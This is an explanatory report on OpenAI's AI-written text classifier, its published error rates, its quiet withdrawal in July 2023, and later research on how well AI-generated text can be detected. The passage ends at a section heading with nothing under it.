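# OpenAI's AI-written text classifier and its withdrawal in July 2023

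## The classifier and its published error rates

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free web tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

The tool was a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case human-written and AI-written text. A user pasted in a passage and got one of five labels, ranging from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. This after-the-fact detection relied only on the passage's wording, not on a mark that the generating model had deliberately left in the text.

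ChatGPT had come out two months before, on 30 November 2022, and students soon found that it could answer take-home test questions. O'Brien and Gecker (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, that New York City, Los Angeles and other large districts had begun to block it by the time American schools reopened in January. Seattle blocked it in December and then restored teachers' access. Sciences Po, a leading French university, banned it and warned that students who used it secretly could face exclusion. Devin Page, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district, expected districts to lift their blocks eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was running.

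OpenAI had released an earlier detector in 2019, alongside the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model, training it further to tell GPT-2's writing from WebText, the collection of web text used to train GPT-2. The detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2. OpenAI judged that too low for a detector working alone and wanted people to combine it with metadata, human judgment and public education. It also predicted that detection would get harder as models grew.

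### How OpenAI built it

OpenAI's launch post, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Lama Ahmad, Scott Aaronson and Jan Leike, describes the method in one paragraph. The team fine-tuned a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. To make the pairs, it divided texts it believed to be human-written into prompts and responses, then collected new responses to the prompts from a range of language models, some from OpenAI and some from other organisations.

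If the human training texts were about football and the AI ones about chemistry, a classifier could score very well in training by telling the topics apart. When the human and AI texts answer the same prompt, it has to learn some difference in the writing.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, the human texts came from a Wikipedia dataset, WebText (a collection of popular web pages), and sample answers that paid writers had produced to train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that follows instructions. OpenAI conceded that these texts might not represent every type of human writing. All three sources differ from school homework.

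The trained model gives each text a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like the AI-written examples in its training data. A detector flags texts that score above a set threshold. OpenAI set a high threshold for the web version to limit how many human-written texts it would wrongly mark as "likely" AI-written.

Nobody could explain why the classifier gave a particular text its label. "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to," Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker. A teacher who pasted in an essay got a label without a reason, so the label was the only evidence they could show the student.

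### Purpose and stated limits

OpenAI described the classifier as not fully reliable but released it, partly to learn from users whether an imperfect detector was useful. It hoped that good classifiers could help counter automated misinformation campaigns, students submitting AI work as their own, and chatbots posing as people. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not evaluated the classifier on student essays, disinformation campaigns or chat transcripts. OpenAI also had not tested it on texts written jointly by a person and an AI, which The Decoder thought likely to be among the most common cases in practice.

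In its launch post, OpenAI called the classifier "very unreliable" on texts below 1,000 characters (roughly 150 to 250 words), and the web page refused to score anything shorter. Short answers contain too little linguistic or stylistic information to distinguish human from AI writing, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), a review of detectors for use in testing, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI's model. OpenAI also recommended the tool only for English, because it performed significantly worse in other languages, and warned that it was unreliable on code.

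The classifier could not tell whether a person or an AI had written very predictable text. OpenAI gave the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is the same whoever writes it. Few school assignments are that rigid, but definitions and standard proofs allow only slightly more variation.

People could also edit AI text until the classifier no longer flagged it. OpenAI could retrain the classifier on successful edits, but it did not know whether detectors would have the advantage in the long run.

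OpenAI's last warning was that the classifier was "sometimes extremely confident in a wrong prediction" on text very different from its training data. Users cannot avoid these errors by acting only on high scores, because the wrong predictions also have high scores. OpenAI advised using the tool to complement other evidence about where a text came from, never as the main basis for a decision. Leike repeated the advice on launch day in Axios' *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023).

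### Five labels and two rates

Two numbers describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of detectors on the market, put this in symbols. A detector gives each text a score s and flags it when s reaches the threshold τ. Then

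- true positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ | AI-written)
- false positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ | human-written)

where the bar means "given that the text is". Raising τ can only lower the two rates or leave them where they are. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how much AI text to miss in return for fewer false accusations.

OpenAI's published figures were a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. It measured them on what it called a challenge set of English texts. Both describe the top label alone. The full breakdown, which The Decoder reproduced from OpenAI's documentation, looks like this:

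| Label | Score | Share of human-written texts | Share of AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to be AI-generated | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely to be AI-generated | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly AI-generated | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely AI-generated | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

A teacher already suspicious of a student might well take "possibly AI-generated" as confirmation. This in effect lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.9, at which the tool catches 54% of AI texts (26 plus 28) and wrongly flags 30% of human ones (9 plus 21).

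The classifier gave only 20% of the human-written texts a label on the human side of the scale, and gave 30% a label on the AI side. It labeled the other half "unclear".

Dividing one column by the other gives the strength of each label as evidence. "Likely" was about 2.9 times as common among AI texts as among human ones, and "possibly" only 1.3 times. "Very unlikely" was 2.5 times as common among human texts, while "unlikely" and "unclear" were each about 1.5 times as common, which made them almost equally strong evidence of human authorship.

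### What a flag was worth

A teacher cannot work out from these two rates alone how likely it is that an AI wrote a flagged essay, because both rates are calculated from texts whose origin is already known. The teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts the teacher checks.

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through the classifier and an AI wrote 200 of them. The classifier would give its top label to 26% of the AI-written essays, or 52, and to 9% of the 800 human-written essays, or 72. Of the 124 flagged essays, 42% would be AI-written and the rest would be the students' own work.

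Now let the base rate be 50%. The classifier flags 130 of the 500 AI essays and 45 of the 500 human ones, and 130 out of 175 is 74%. The classifier has not changed at all between the two schools. For any base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

26b / (26b + 9(1 − b))

which passes one half when b is about 26%. In a class where fewer than a quarter of the essays come from an AI, a flag from the top label is more likely wrong than right.

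Counting "possibly" as a flag lowers the share of flags that are correct. At a base rate of 20%, the school would have 108 correct flags and 240 false ones, so 31% of its flags would be correct. At a base rate of 50%, 64% would be correct.

An essay that did not get the top label could still be AI-written. In the first school, 876 of the 1,000 essays would go unflagged, and an AI wrote 148 of those, or 17%, compared with 20% of all the essays. A "very unlikely" label would lower the chance that an AI wrote an essay to 9%, but only 44 essays would get one.

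Even much more accurate detectors also produce mostly false flags when AI-written text is rare. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If an AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector would produce 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 16% of its flags would be correct. If an AI wrote half the essays, 95% of its flags would be correct. At a base rate of 1%, about 3% of the flags from OpenAI's classifier would have been correct.

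Teachers seldom know the base rate of AI-written work, and it has changed over time. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. From 2023 the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose by around 20 percentage points a year, reaching 56% in the 2025 cycle. The share of essays flagged was lower, because each applicant wrote five, and those who used AI in the 2023 and 2024 cycles submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays. If a detector's error rates had stayed fixed, an essay it flagged for that admissions office would still have been much more likely to be AI-written in 2025 than in 2022.

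### Familiar and unfamiliar text

All of these calculations assume rates of 26% and 9%, which OpenAI measured on one set of texts. Its other results suggest how much the rates could differ on another set.

On the challenge set, the classifier's AUC was 0.66. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups, regardless of the cut-off a user picks. The table of labels allows a rough check. Given one random AI text and one random human text from the challenge set, choosing the one with the more AI-leaning label, or choosing at random if the labels match, would identify the AI text 64% of the time. Using the exact scores would raise this figure slightly because they are finer than the five labels.

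The classifier's AUC was 0.97 on the validation set but 0.66 on the challenge set. Developers normally hold back part of the data they collect for training as a validation set, so its texts come from the same sources the model learned from. The gap therefore suggests that much of what the classifier learned was specific to those sources. It could tell Wikipedia articles and web pages from the machine-written versions in its own collection, but it was much less able to identify AI text in other writing. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the challenge texts were harder to classify, for instance if stronger models wrote the AI half.

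The Decoder reported that OpenAI also tested its older detector on both sets. The older detector had an AUC of 0.95 on the validation set, only slightly below the new one, and 0.43 on the challenge set. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. Given a human text and an AI text from the challenge set, the older detector more often rated the human text as likelier to be AI-written. On the validation results alone, both detectors would have seemed excellent and about equally good.

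Later work found the same weakness in detectors generally. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of several detector families, every family lost between 5 and 30 AUC points when trained on one collection of texts and tested on another. OpenAI's classifier lost 31 points. The old GPT-2 detector has continued to perform poorly. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs from 0.46 to 0.73 for it on four newer benchmarks. Jabarian and Imas measured AUCs between 0.40 and 0.78 for a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output when they tested it on text from four models from 2024 and 2025.

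Shen and colleagues also reproduced the confident errors that OpenAI had warned of. They trained a detector on nine subject areas and tested it on a tenth, rotating through all ten. The detector gave 3,019 (60%) of 5,000 human-written texts from the areas left out of training a score of at least 0.95 for machine authorship. The average AUC over the ten rounds was still 0.93. AUC depends only on how often machine-written texts score higher than human-written ones, so it can stay high even when many human-written texts score above a threshold that a user would think strict.

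OpenAI's threshold of 0.98 looks strict because, if the scores had been well-calibrated probabilities for an even mix of human and AI texts, at least 98 in every 100 texts above it would have been AI-written. The challenge set's figures put the number at 74 in 100. A high threshold keeps false positives rare only on text that resembles the text its developers used to set it.

The error rate could also be lower on some kinds of text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New AI-Detector Isn't Great at Detecting AI* describes a small trial at the launch. The reporter pasted in about ten recent Gizmodo articles, and the classifier labeled every one "very unlikely" to be AI-generated, a label it gave to only 5% of the human texts in the challenge set. The sample is tiny and comes from one site, but this result would be almost impossible if the classifier performed the same way on Gizmodo articles as on the challenge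 set. The most likely explanation is that professional web writing resembles WebText. The false positive rate may have been well under 9% for such articles and well over 9% for writing less similar to the training data. OpenAI had no figure for student essays.

The classifier did worse when the same reporter tested it on AI text. It rated a fake news story by ChatGPT and ChatGPT's article about itself as "possibly" AI-generated, and rated a passage from an article that the news site CNET had produced with AI assistance as "unlikely" to be AI-generated.

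The classifier also performed worse on text from larger models, which The Decoder took to mean that large models write with fewer predictable patterns. OpenAI had predicted this decline in 2019. Because the models people used were getting larger, the error rates measured in January 2023 probably understated the tool's errors on later text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already suggested that such detectors might have a half-life of only a few months.

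## The withdrawal in July 2023 and how it was disclosed

While the classifier was still online, researchers outside OpenAI tested it on texts whose origin they knew. Two of these tests are detailed enough to compare with OpenAI's published figures. In both, the classifier wrongly flagged human writing less often than those figures would predict, and it missed most AI text that software had paraphrased or polished.

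### Outside tests of the classifier

*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 detectors on 54 English documents. Nine researchers supplied six documents each. Each researcher wrote one in English at about undergraduate level and one in another language, which was then machine-translated. ChatGPT wrote the other four. The researchers left two of those unchanged, edited one by hand, and paraphrased one with the program Quillbot. None of the human texts had been online, so no language model could have trained on them.

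OpenAI's tool came eighth or ninth, depending on the scoring method. When only the extreme labels counted as correct ("very unlikely" for a human text, "likely" for an AI one), its accuracy was 54%, tied with the free detector GPTZero for eighth place. With half marks for "unlikely" on human texts and "possibly" on AI ones, its accuracy rose to 62%, but it came ninth. The third method gave 16 points for the best label and halved the points with each step towards the worst. The tool scored 68% on that scale and again came ninth, though the figure is generous because "unclear" still earned a quarter of the points.

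Only one set of labels fits all three scores, so the tool's answers can be worked out from them:

| Nine documents of each type | Likely AI | Possibly AI | Unclear | Unlikely AI | Very unlikely AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Human, machine-translated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| ChatGPT, first set | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, second set | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
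| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by Quillbot | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The tool gave none of the 18 human documents a label on the AI side. On OpenAI's challenge set, it gave such labels to 30% of human texts. At that rate, 18 human texts in a row would avoid such a label about once in 600 tries. One likely reason for the difference is length, since the human documents were about 10,000 characters long and OpenAI had found the classifier more reliable on longer texts.

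The tool missed 16 of the 36 ChatGPT documents, if "unclear" counts as a miss. It caught 13 of the 18 unaltered documents but only two of the nine that Quillbot had paraphrased. The researchers had made the two sets of unaltered documents in the same way, yet the tool labeled two documents "likely" in one set and seven in the other. They suspected a mistake of their own, so they checked their results and uploaded some of the documents again. The scores were different the second time, and the researchers attributed the discrepancy to inconsistency in the tool.

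OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, still online as a free demo, came third in the same test. It fully recognised 17 of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts, while the new classifier fully recognised nine, but it also wrongly flagged two of the machine-translated documents. OpenAI had said at launch that the new classifier was "significantly more reliable" than the old one on text from recent systems. A test with 54 documents is too small to show which was better, but the results gave users little reason to prefer the new classifier for detecting ChatGPT text.

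In *Check Me If You Can*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the classifier on far more text, all of it abstracts of research papers. They had ChatGPT write abstracts from a title, complete half-finished ones and polish finished ones. For each task in each of three fields, they gave the classifier 300 human abstracts and 300 from ChatGPT. The table shows its results for full-length abstracts, where "flagged" means rated either "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated.

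| Field | Human, "unclear" | Human, flagged | ChatGPT-written, flagged | ChatGPT-polished, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 45.3% | 3.7% | 80.7% | 6.3% |
| Physics | 28.3% | 2.0% | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 14.0% | 2.0% | 63.0% | 6.0% |

Liu and colleagues counted "unclear" as a wrong answer. This put the tool's accuracy on human-written computer science abstracts at 51%, although it flagged fewer than 4% of them as AI-written. In a school, a false flag is much more serious than an "unclear" result because it can start a disciplinary case rather than just waste a teacher's time.

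The classifier almost never detected ChatGPT's work in the polished abstracts. A researcher had written each of those abstracts before ChatGPT reworded it, and some people would not call the result AI-written. For the completion task, Liu and colleagues submitted only the second half of each abstract, and the classifier more often mislabeled these shorter passages or labeled them "unclear". In computer science, the share of human passages labeled "unclear" rose to 54%.

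Neither test used students' coursework, so the tool's error rate on such work, which mattered most to schools, was still unknown in July. On unaltered, full-length texts, the tool did better in both tests than in OpenAI's own, if a rating of "possibly" AI-generated counts as a flag. Outsiders had not found it performing far below its published figures.

### The note of 20 July

OpenAI disclosed the withdrawal in a two-sentence, 57-word note at the top of the January launch post. It wrote that, as of 20 July 2023, the classifier was "no longer available due to its low rate of accuracy". Goodwin reported in *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available* that the tool's address showed only a "Page Not Found" message.

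A user on OpenAI's forum who had seen that message for more than three days asked whether the company had removed the tool. The user had relied on it for work and wanted official confirmation. Another member thought the tool was probably gone permanently and suggested emailing support.

Tech.co reported on 25 July that OpenAI had not shared the news widely and that another site, Decrypt, had spotted the note first. More coverage followed that week, including Kelly's *ChatGPT creator pulls AI detection tool due to ‘low rate of accuracy’* for CNN, and much of it used the word "quietly".

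The withdrawal mattered to universities that used AI detectors. Times Higher Education reported that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to universities, had checked 65 million essays with its own AI detector in three months. Turnitin said that 98% of its customers had adopted the detector. Melissa Del Castillo, a librarian at Florida International University, asked fellow librarians in *AI detector fail* whether looking for a reliable detector was "a fruitless journey". Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney, argued that if OpenAI had given up despite its inside information, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin". In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues also took the withdrawal as a sign that detecting AI-written text is hard, even for the company that owns GPT.

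Walsh's argument is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier made little use of inside information. It relied only on a text's wording, so another company could have built something similar. In Weber-Wulff and colleagues' test, Turnitin's detector identified all 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts and flagged no human-written texts as AI-generated. However, Turnitin knew that the documents came from a test, while the makers of the free tools did not.

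In the second sentence of the note, OpenAI wrote that it was working to incorporate feedback, but it did not describe the feedback or explain what it would improve now that the tool was offline. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) took this to mean that an improved version might return. OpenAI also wrote that it was researching "more effective provenance techniques for text". Provenance is information about where content came from. A classifier lacks this information and has to guess the origin from the wording. This suggested a change of method, but OpenAI promised only research and set no date.

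The sentence ended with a firmer commitment that OpenAI had made to develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content" was AI-generated. The commitment did not cover text, and its wording comes almost verbatim from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight voluntary commitments. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the Biden administration announced the list on 21 July for seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection.

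The fifth item is the relevant one. The companies agreed to build provenance or watermarking systems for AI-generated audio and visual content, along with tools to check whether a particular item came from their own system. The mark would identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. Even for sound and images, the promise had limits:

- It applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, such as GPT-4 or, for images, DALL-E 2.
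- It applied only to systems that a company introduced after it had developed its watermark.
- It left out content that people could easily tell from reality, and recognisable AI voices such as the default voices of assistants.

The item does not mention text, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the same list without adding anything about text. A teacher reading the note quickly could still have taken its ending as a promise to replace the detector. Silicon Republic's summary, which described the commitments as including "watermarking AI content", left out the restriction.

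The date in OpenAI's note is 20 July, but the note mentions a commitment that the White House announced on 21 July. OpenAI may have mentioned the commitment early, but more probably it took the tool down on 20 July and posted the note a day or more later.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI published no new measurements with the note, so the only accuracy figures on the page were still the 26% and 9% from January. If those figures showed a low rate of accuracy in July, they had also shown one when OpenAI released the tool. OpenAI did not indicate in the note whether the classifier's performance or the company's opinion of it had changed in those six months.

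Low accuracy is the only reason OpenAI gave at the time, and anything more specific is a guess. Performance may have fallen after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, because OpenAI already knew that the classifier did worse on text from larger models, but it released no figures for GPT-4. Teachers may have been relying on the labels more than OpenAI had advised. Or OpenAI may have learned whether an imperfect detector was useful. Its later advice to teachers gives the last two guesses some support. OpenAI did not report an answer in the note, and the teachers who had sent feedback could not see what had resulted from it.

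The note also gave no advice to people who had already acted on a result, such as whether a teacher who had reported a student because of a "likely" label should reopen the case. The White House commitments did not cover what companies should tell users when they withdraw a tool. The sixth commitment covers reporting the limitations of significant new models when companies release them.

### OpenAI's later advice to teachers

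OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in August 2023, when it published a guide to using ChatGPT in the classroom. Entrepreneur reported that in the accompanying FAQ, OpenAI answered the question "Do AI detectors work?" with "In short, no." Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits that AI Writing Detectors Don't Work* (2023) reproduced the passage in which OpenAI added that no tool, including its own, had been shown to reliably distinguish AI text from human text.

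OpenAI has since softened its answer to whether AI detectors work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits AI Text Detectors Don't Really Work* quotes a version that begins "In short, no, not in our experience." By early September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the "no". Its page *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* now answers "In short, not in our experience", and OpenAI declines to comment there on other developers' detectors. Further down the same page, however, OpenAI writes in brackets that these tools "cannot" accurately identify AI-generated content.

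The help page gives some of the reasoning missing from the note. OpenAI writes that the detector it trained had labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. There were also signs that it could disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language, or whose writing was formulaic or concise. OpenAI concluded that detectors were not reliable enough, given that teachers might use them to make judgements with lasting consequences for students.

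It gives no figures or dates for these findings. If OpenAI saw those signs while the tool was still running, teachers needed to hear about them then. The launch post's warning about other languages did not cover people writing in English as their second language. Weber-Wulff and colleagues' machine-translated documents do not settle the point about second-language writers, because a translation program produced the English.

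The page has also become vaguer about the classifier. In 2023 OpenAI included itself among the companies that had released a detector. As of 2026, it writes that it "tried to train" a detector and doesn't mention that the public used it for almost six months.

Instead of using detectors, OpenAI suggests that teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations to show the class how they used it. It also warns against asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay, because its answers have no basis in fact.

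### Weighing OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI deserves credit for much of how it handled the classifier. It published the tool's poor error rates and clear warnings on the day of release, and it later took the tool down, giving low accuracy as the reason. It also left the original post and its figures in place under the withdrawal note, so anyone can still check what it had claimed.

OpenAI handled the disclosure much worse than the decision to withdraw the classifier. At launch, it had described the method, listed six limitations and linked to a feedback form for teachers and students. When it withdrew the tool, it wrote only two sentences, on a page that someone who had bookmarked the tool had no reason to visit. It could have put the same two sentences on the error page with almost no effort.

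The early warnings only partly excuse OpenAI. A teacher who had followed them would have treated a flag as one weak piece of evidence and would have had little to undo in July. The teachers who had trusted the labels too much most needed to hear about the withdrawal, and they were the least likely to reread a launch post. The Decoder reported at the launch that using the classifier required an OpenAI account, so OpenAI could have emailed the account holders and told them to review any decision based on a flag. The unanswered question on its forum suggests that it did not.

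## Whether AI text can be detected from its wording

Many people inferred in 2023 that if OpenAI could not detect ChatGPT's text, nobody could. Walsh's remark about Turnitin was one version of this. The inference holds only if OpenAI used better information than outsiders had, the classifier was the best tool OpenAI could build, and whatever defeated the classifier would also defeat every other detector.

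OpenAI's classifier judged wording alone, although the company had better information. It could instead have calculated the probability its own model assigned to each word of an essay. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that detectors of this kind work best with access to the model that wrote the text. OpenAI could also have stored ChatGPT's answers and searched them for passages close to a submitted essay, though this would have somewhat reduced its users' privacy.

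There is also little reason to think the classifier was OpenAI's best effort. The company released it two months after ChatGPT and took it down without releasing a successor. In Weber-Wulff and colleagues' 2023 test, at least seven of the other 13 detectors scored higher. Whether every detector faces the same obstacle depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing.

### The theoretical limit

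Sadasivan and colleagues gave this claim a mathematical form. They treat human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. The total variation distance between them, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. To see what it measures, take any set of texts, such as all those that a detector would flag. Subtract the chance that a human text falls in the set from the chance that an AI text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. So for every detector, at every threshold,

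true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUC is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. If a detector reached the highest true positive rate allowed at every false positive rate from 0 to 1, the area would come to the right-hand side of

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, slightly better than guessing. With TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. But a school needs a low false positive rate, and by the first inequality, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 51% of AI texts at this TV. To catch 90% at the same false positive rate, it would need a TV of at least 0.89.

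The theorem holds for any two distributions and does not specify how far apart human and AI writing are. Sadasivan and colleagues are pessimistic because they also assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely, which shrinks TV. They supported this assumption with two experiments. In one, small neural networks learned an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the original. In the other, the researchers compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after sorting all tokens (words or pieces of words) into five groups to make estimating TV feasible. TV again fell as the models grew. Both experiments used models that were far smaller than ChatGPT and trained only to imitate text. A chatbot gets further training in how to answer, which can give it a style of its own.

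A weak detector does not prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small, because the detector may be bad. On the challenge set, the classifier's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 24 percentage points when "possibly" counted as a flag. TV for those texts was therefore at least 0.24, but it could have been much higher, such as 0.9.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic for anyone who has more text to examine. Suppose a detector sees n samples, all from the same source and independent of one another. Small differences then add up, and the distance between the two possible sources grows roughly as

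TV for n samples ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

where C is a positive number unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples needed for a given AUC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If TV falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the detector needs about 25 times as many samples. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two independent passages together instead of one.

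This result also relies on demanding assumptions. The proof uses the best possible detector, which knows exactly how probable every text is under both distributions, and no real detector knows this. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the proof to samples that depend on one another, as sentences on one topic do, but the detector then needs more samples. Their example is a social media account with many posts, whereas a teacher usually has one essay of fixed length. The student may also have written some paragraphs and pasted in others, in which case the samples would not all come from the same source.

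The two results are compatible, because a whole essay may contain a lot of evidence about whether AI wrote it even if a single sentence contains almost none. The best accuracy a school can achieve depends on the TV for whole essays. Nobody can calculate that directly, but if a detector catches most AI text and flags almost no human text, the first inequality implies that TV is large for the texts it was tested on.

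### How detectors perform now

Jabarian and Imas ran such a test in 2025. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: novel excerpts, news, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. For each passage, they had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart with similar content and length but new wording. The table gives the results for three commercial detectors at a threshold of 0.5. The share missed is 100% minus the true positive rate, shown as a range across the four models.

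| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |

Pangram detected at least 97% of each model's texts without flagging any human-written text, so the total variation distance between the human and AI texts in this collection was about 0.97 or more. The models were much newer than the ones OpenAI's classifier had to detect, so the theoretical limit on detection is unlikely to explain that classifier's poor performance.

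Jabarian and Imas also tuned a separate threshold for each detector and genre. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed no more than 5% of any model's texts in any genre. However, Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they scored, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is. Even so, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the short product reviews. The collection contained no student essays. The University of Chicago and a Google Cloud research programme funded the work. No detector company did, although Google makes one of the four models.

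The most informative independent test of 2026 found a much higher rate of missed AI text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions, the newest from August 2026, rewrite abstracts that a scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It labelled about a third of the rewrites fully human, with rates from 6.5% to 79.8% depending on which model wrote them. Public Japanese research programmes paid for the study.

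Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relation between a model's release date and Pangram's miss rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the easiest of the 23 models to catch. This counts against the assumption that each better model writes more like a person. Pangram also missed more of the rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

Nakajima and Mizuno also built detectors on RoBERTa, as OpenAI had for its GPT-2 detector, and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on rewrites by the same model version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the vendor's earlier versions caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessors. A detector trained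 on GPT-4 caught almost nothing from GPT-5 onward, and detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models caught almost nothing from GPT-4. The AI text could be detected from its wording in every case, but each detector had learned the wording of particular models. OpenAI's classifier had shown a similar weakness when it performed worse on its challenge set than on its validation set.

Retraining on every model does not fully solve this. When Nakajima and Mizuno flagged an abstract if any of the 23 specialised detectors did, they caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

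General-purpose chatbots can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Across 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. A newer version of Pangram also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none of the human texts. One of the twelve authors works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind, so the test is not independent of the products it ranks.

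The same team found that GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was correct 93% of the time. A chatbot may still have no record of writing a particular essay, but a current model can judge the style of a text far better than the models of 2023 and 2024 could.

Texts that a person and an AI produce together remain harder to classify. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, the leading closed models in Desai and colleagues' test missed about a fifth of the AI prose. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an AI had lightly edited similar abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags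 are errors depends on the school's rules, because a flagged student may have done nothing wrong if the school allows AI grammar correction.

The false positive rate depends on which labels count as a detection, as it did with OpenAI's "possibly". Isley and colleagues found low rates for both detectors when they counted only essays labelled "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results.

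Rewriting AI text lowers detection rates by widely varying amounts. After Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through rewriting software, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram's results barely changed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that both detectors missed more than 96% of the texts after a similar step. A detector's score on unaltered AI text is therefore a poor guide to how often it will catch people trying to hide their use of AI.

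In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models, but the test was small. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 200 of them. The larger tests are better evidence that the best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing of the kinds tested, though the share of AI text they miss is much less predictable.

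### Errors that fall on particular writers

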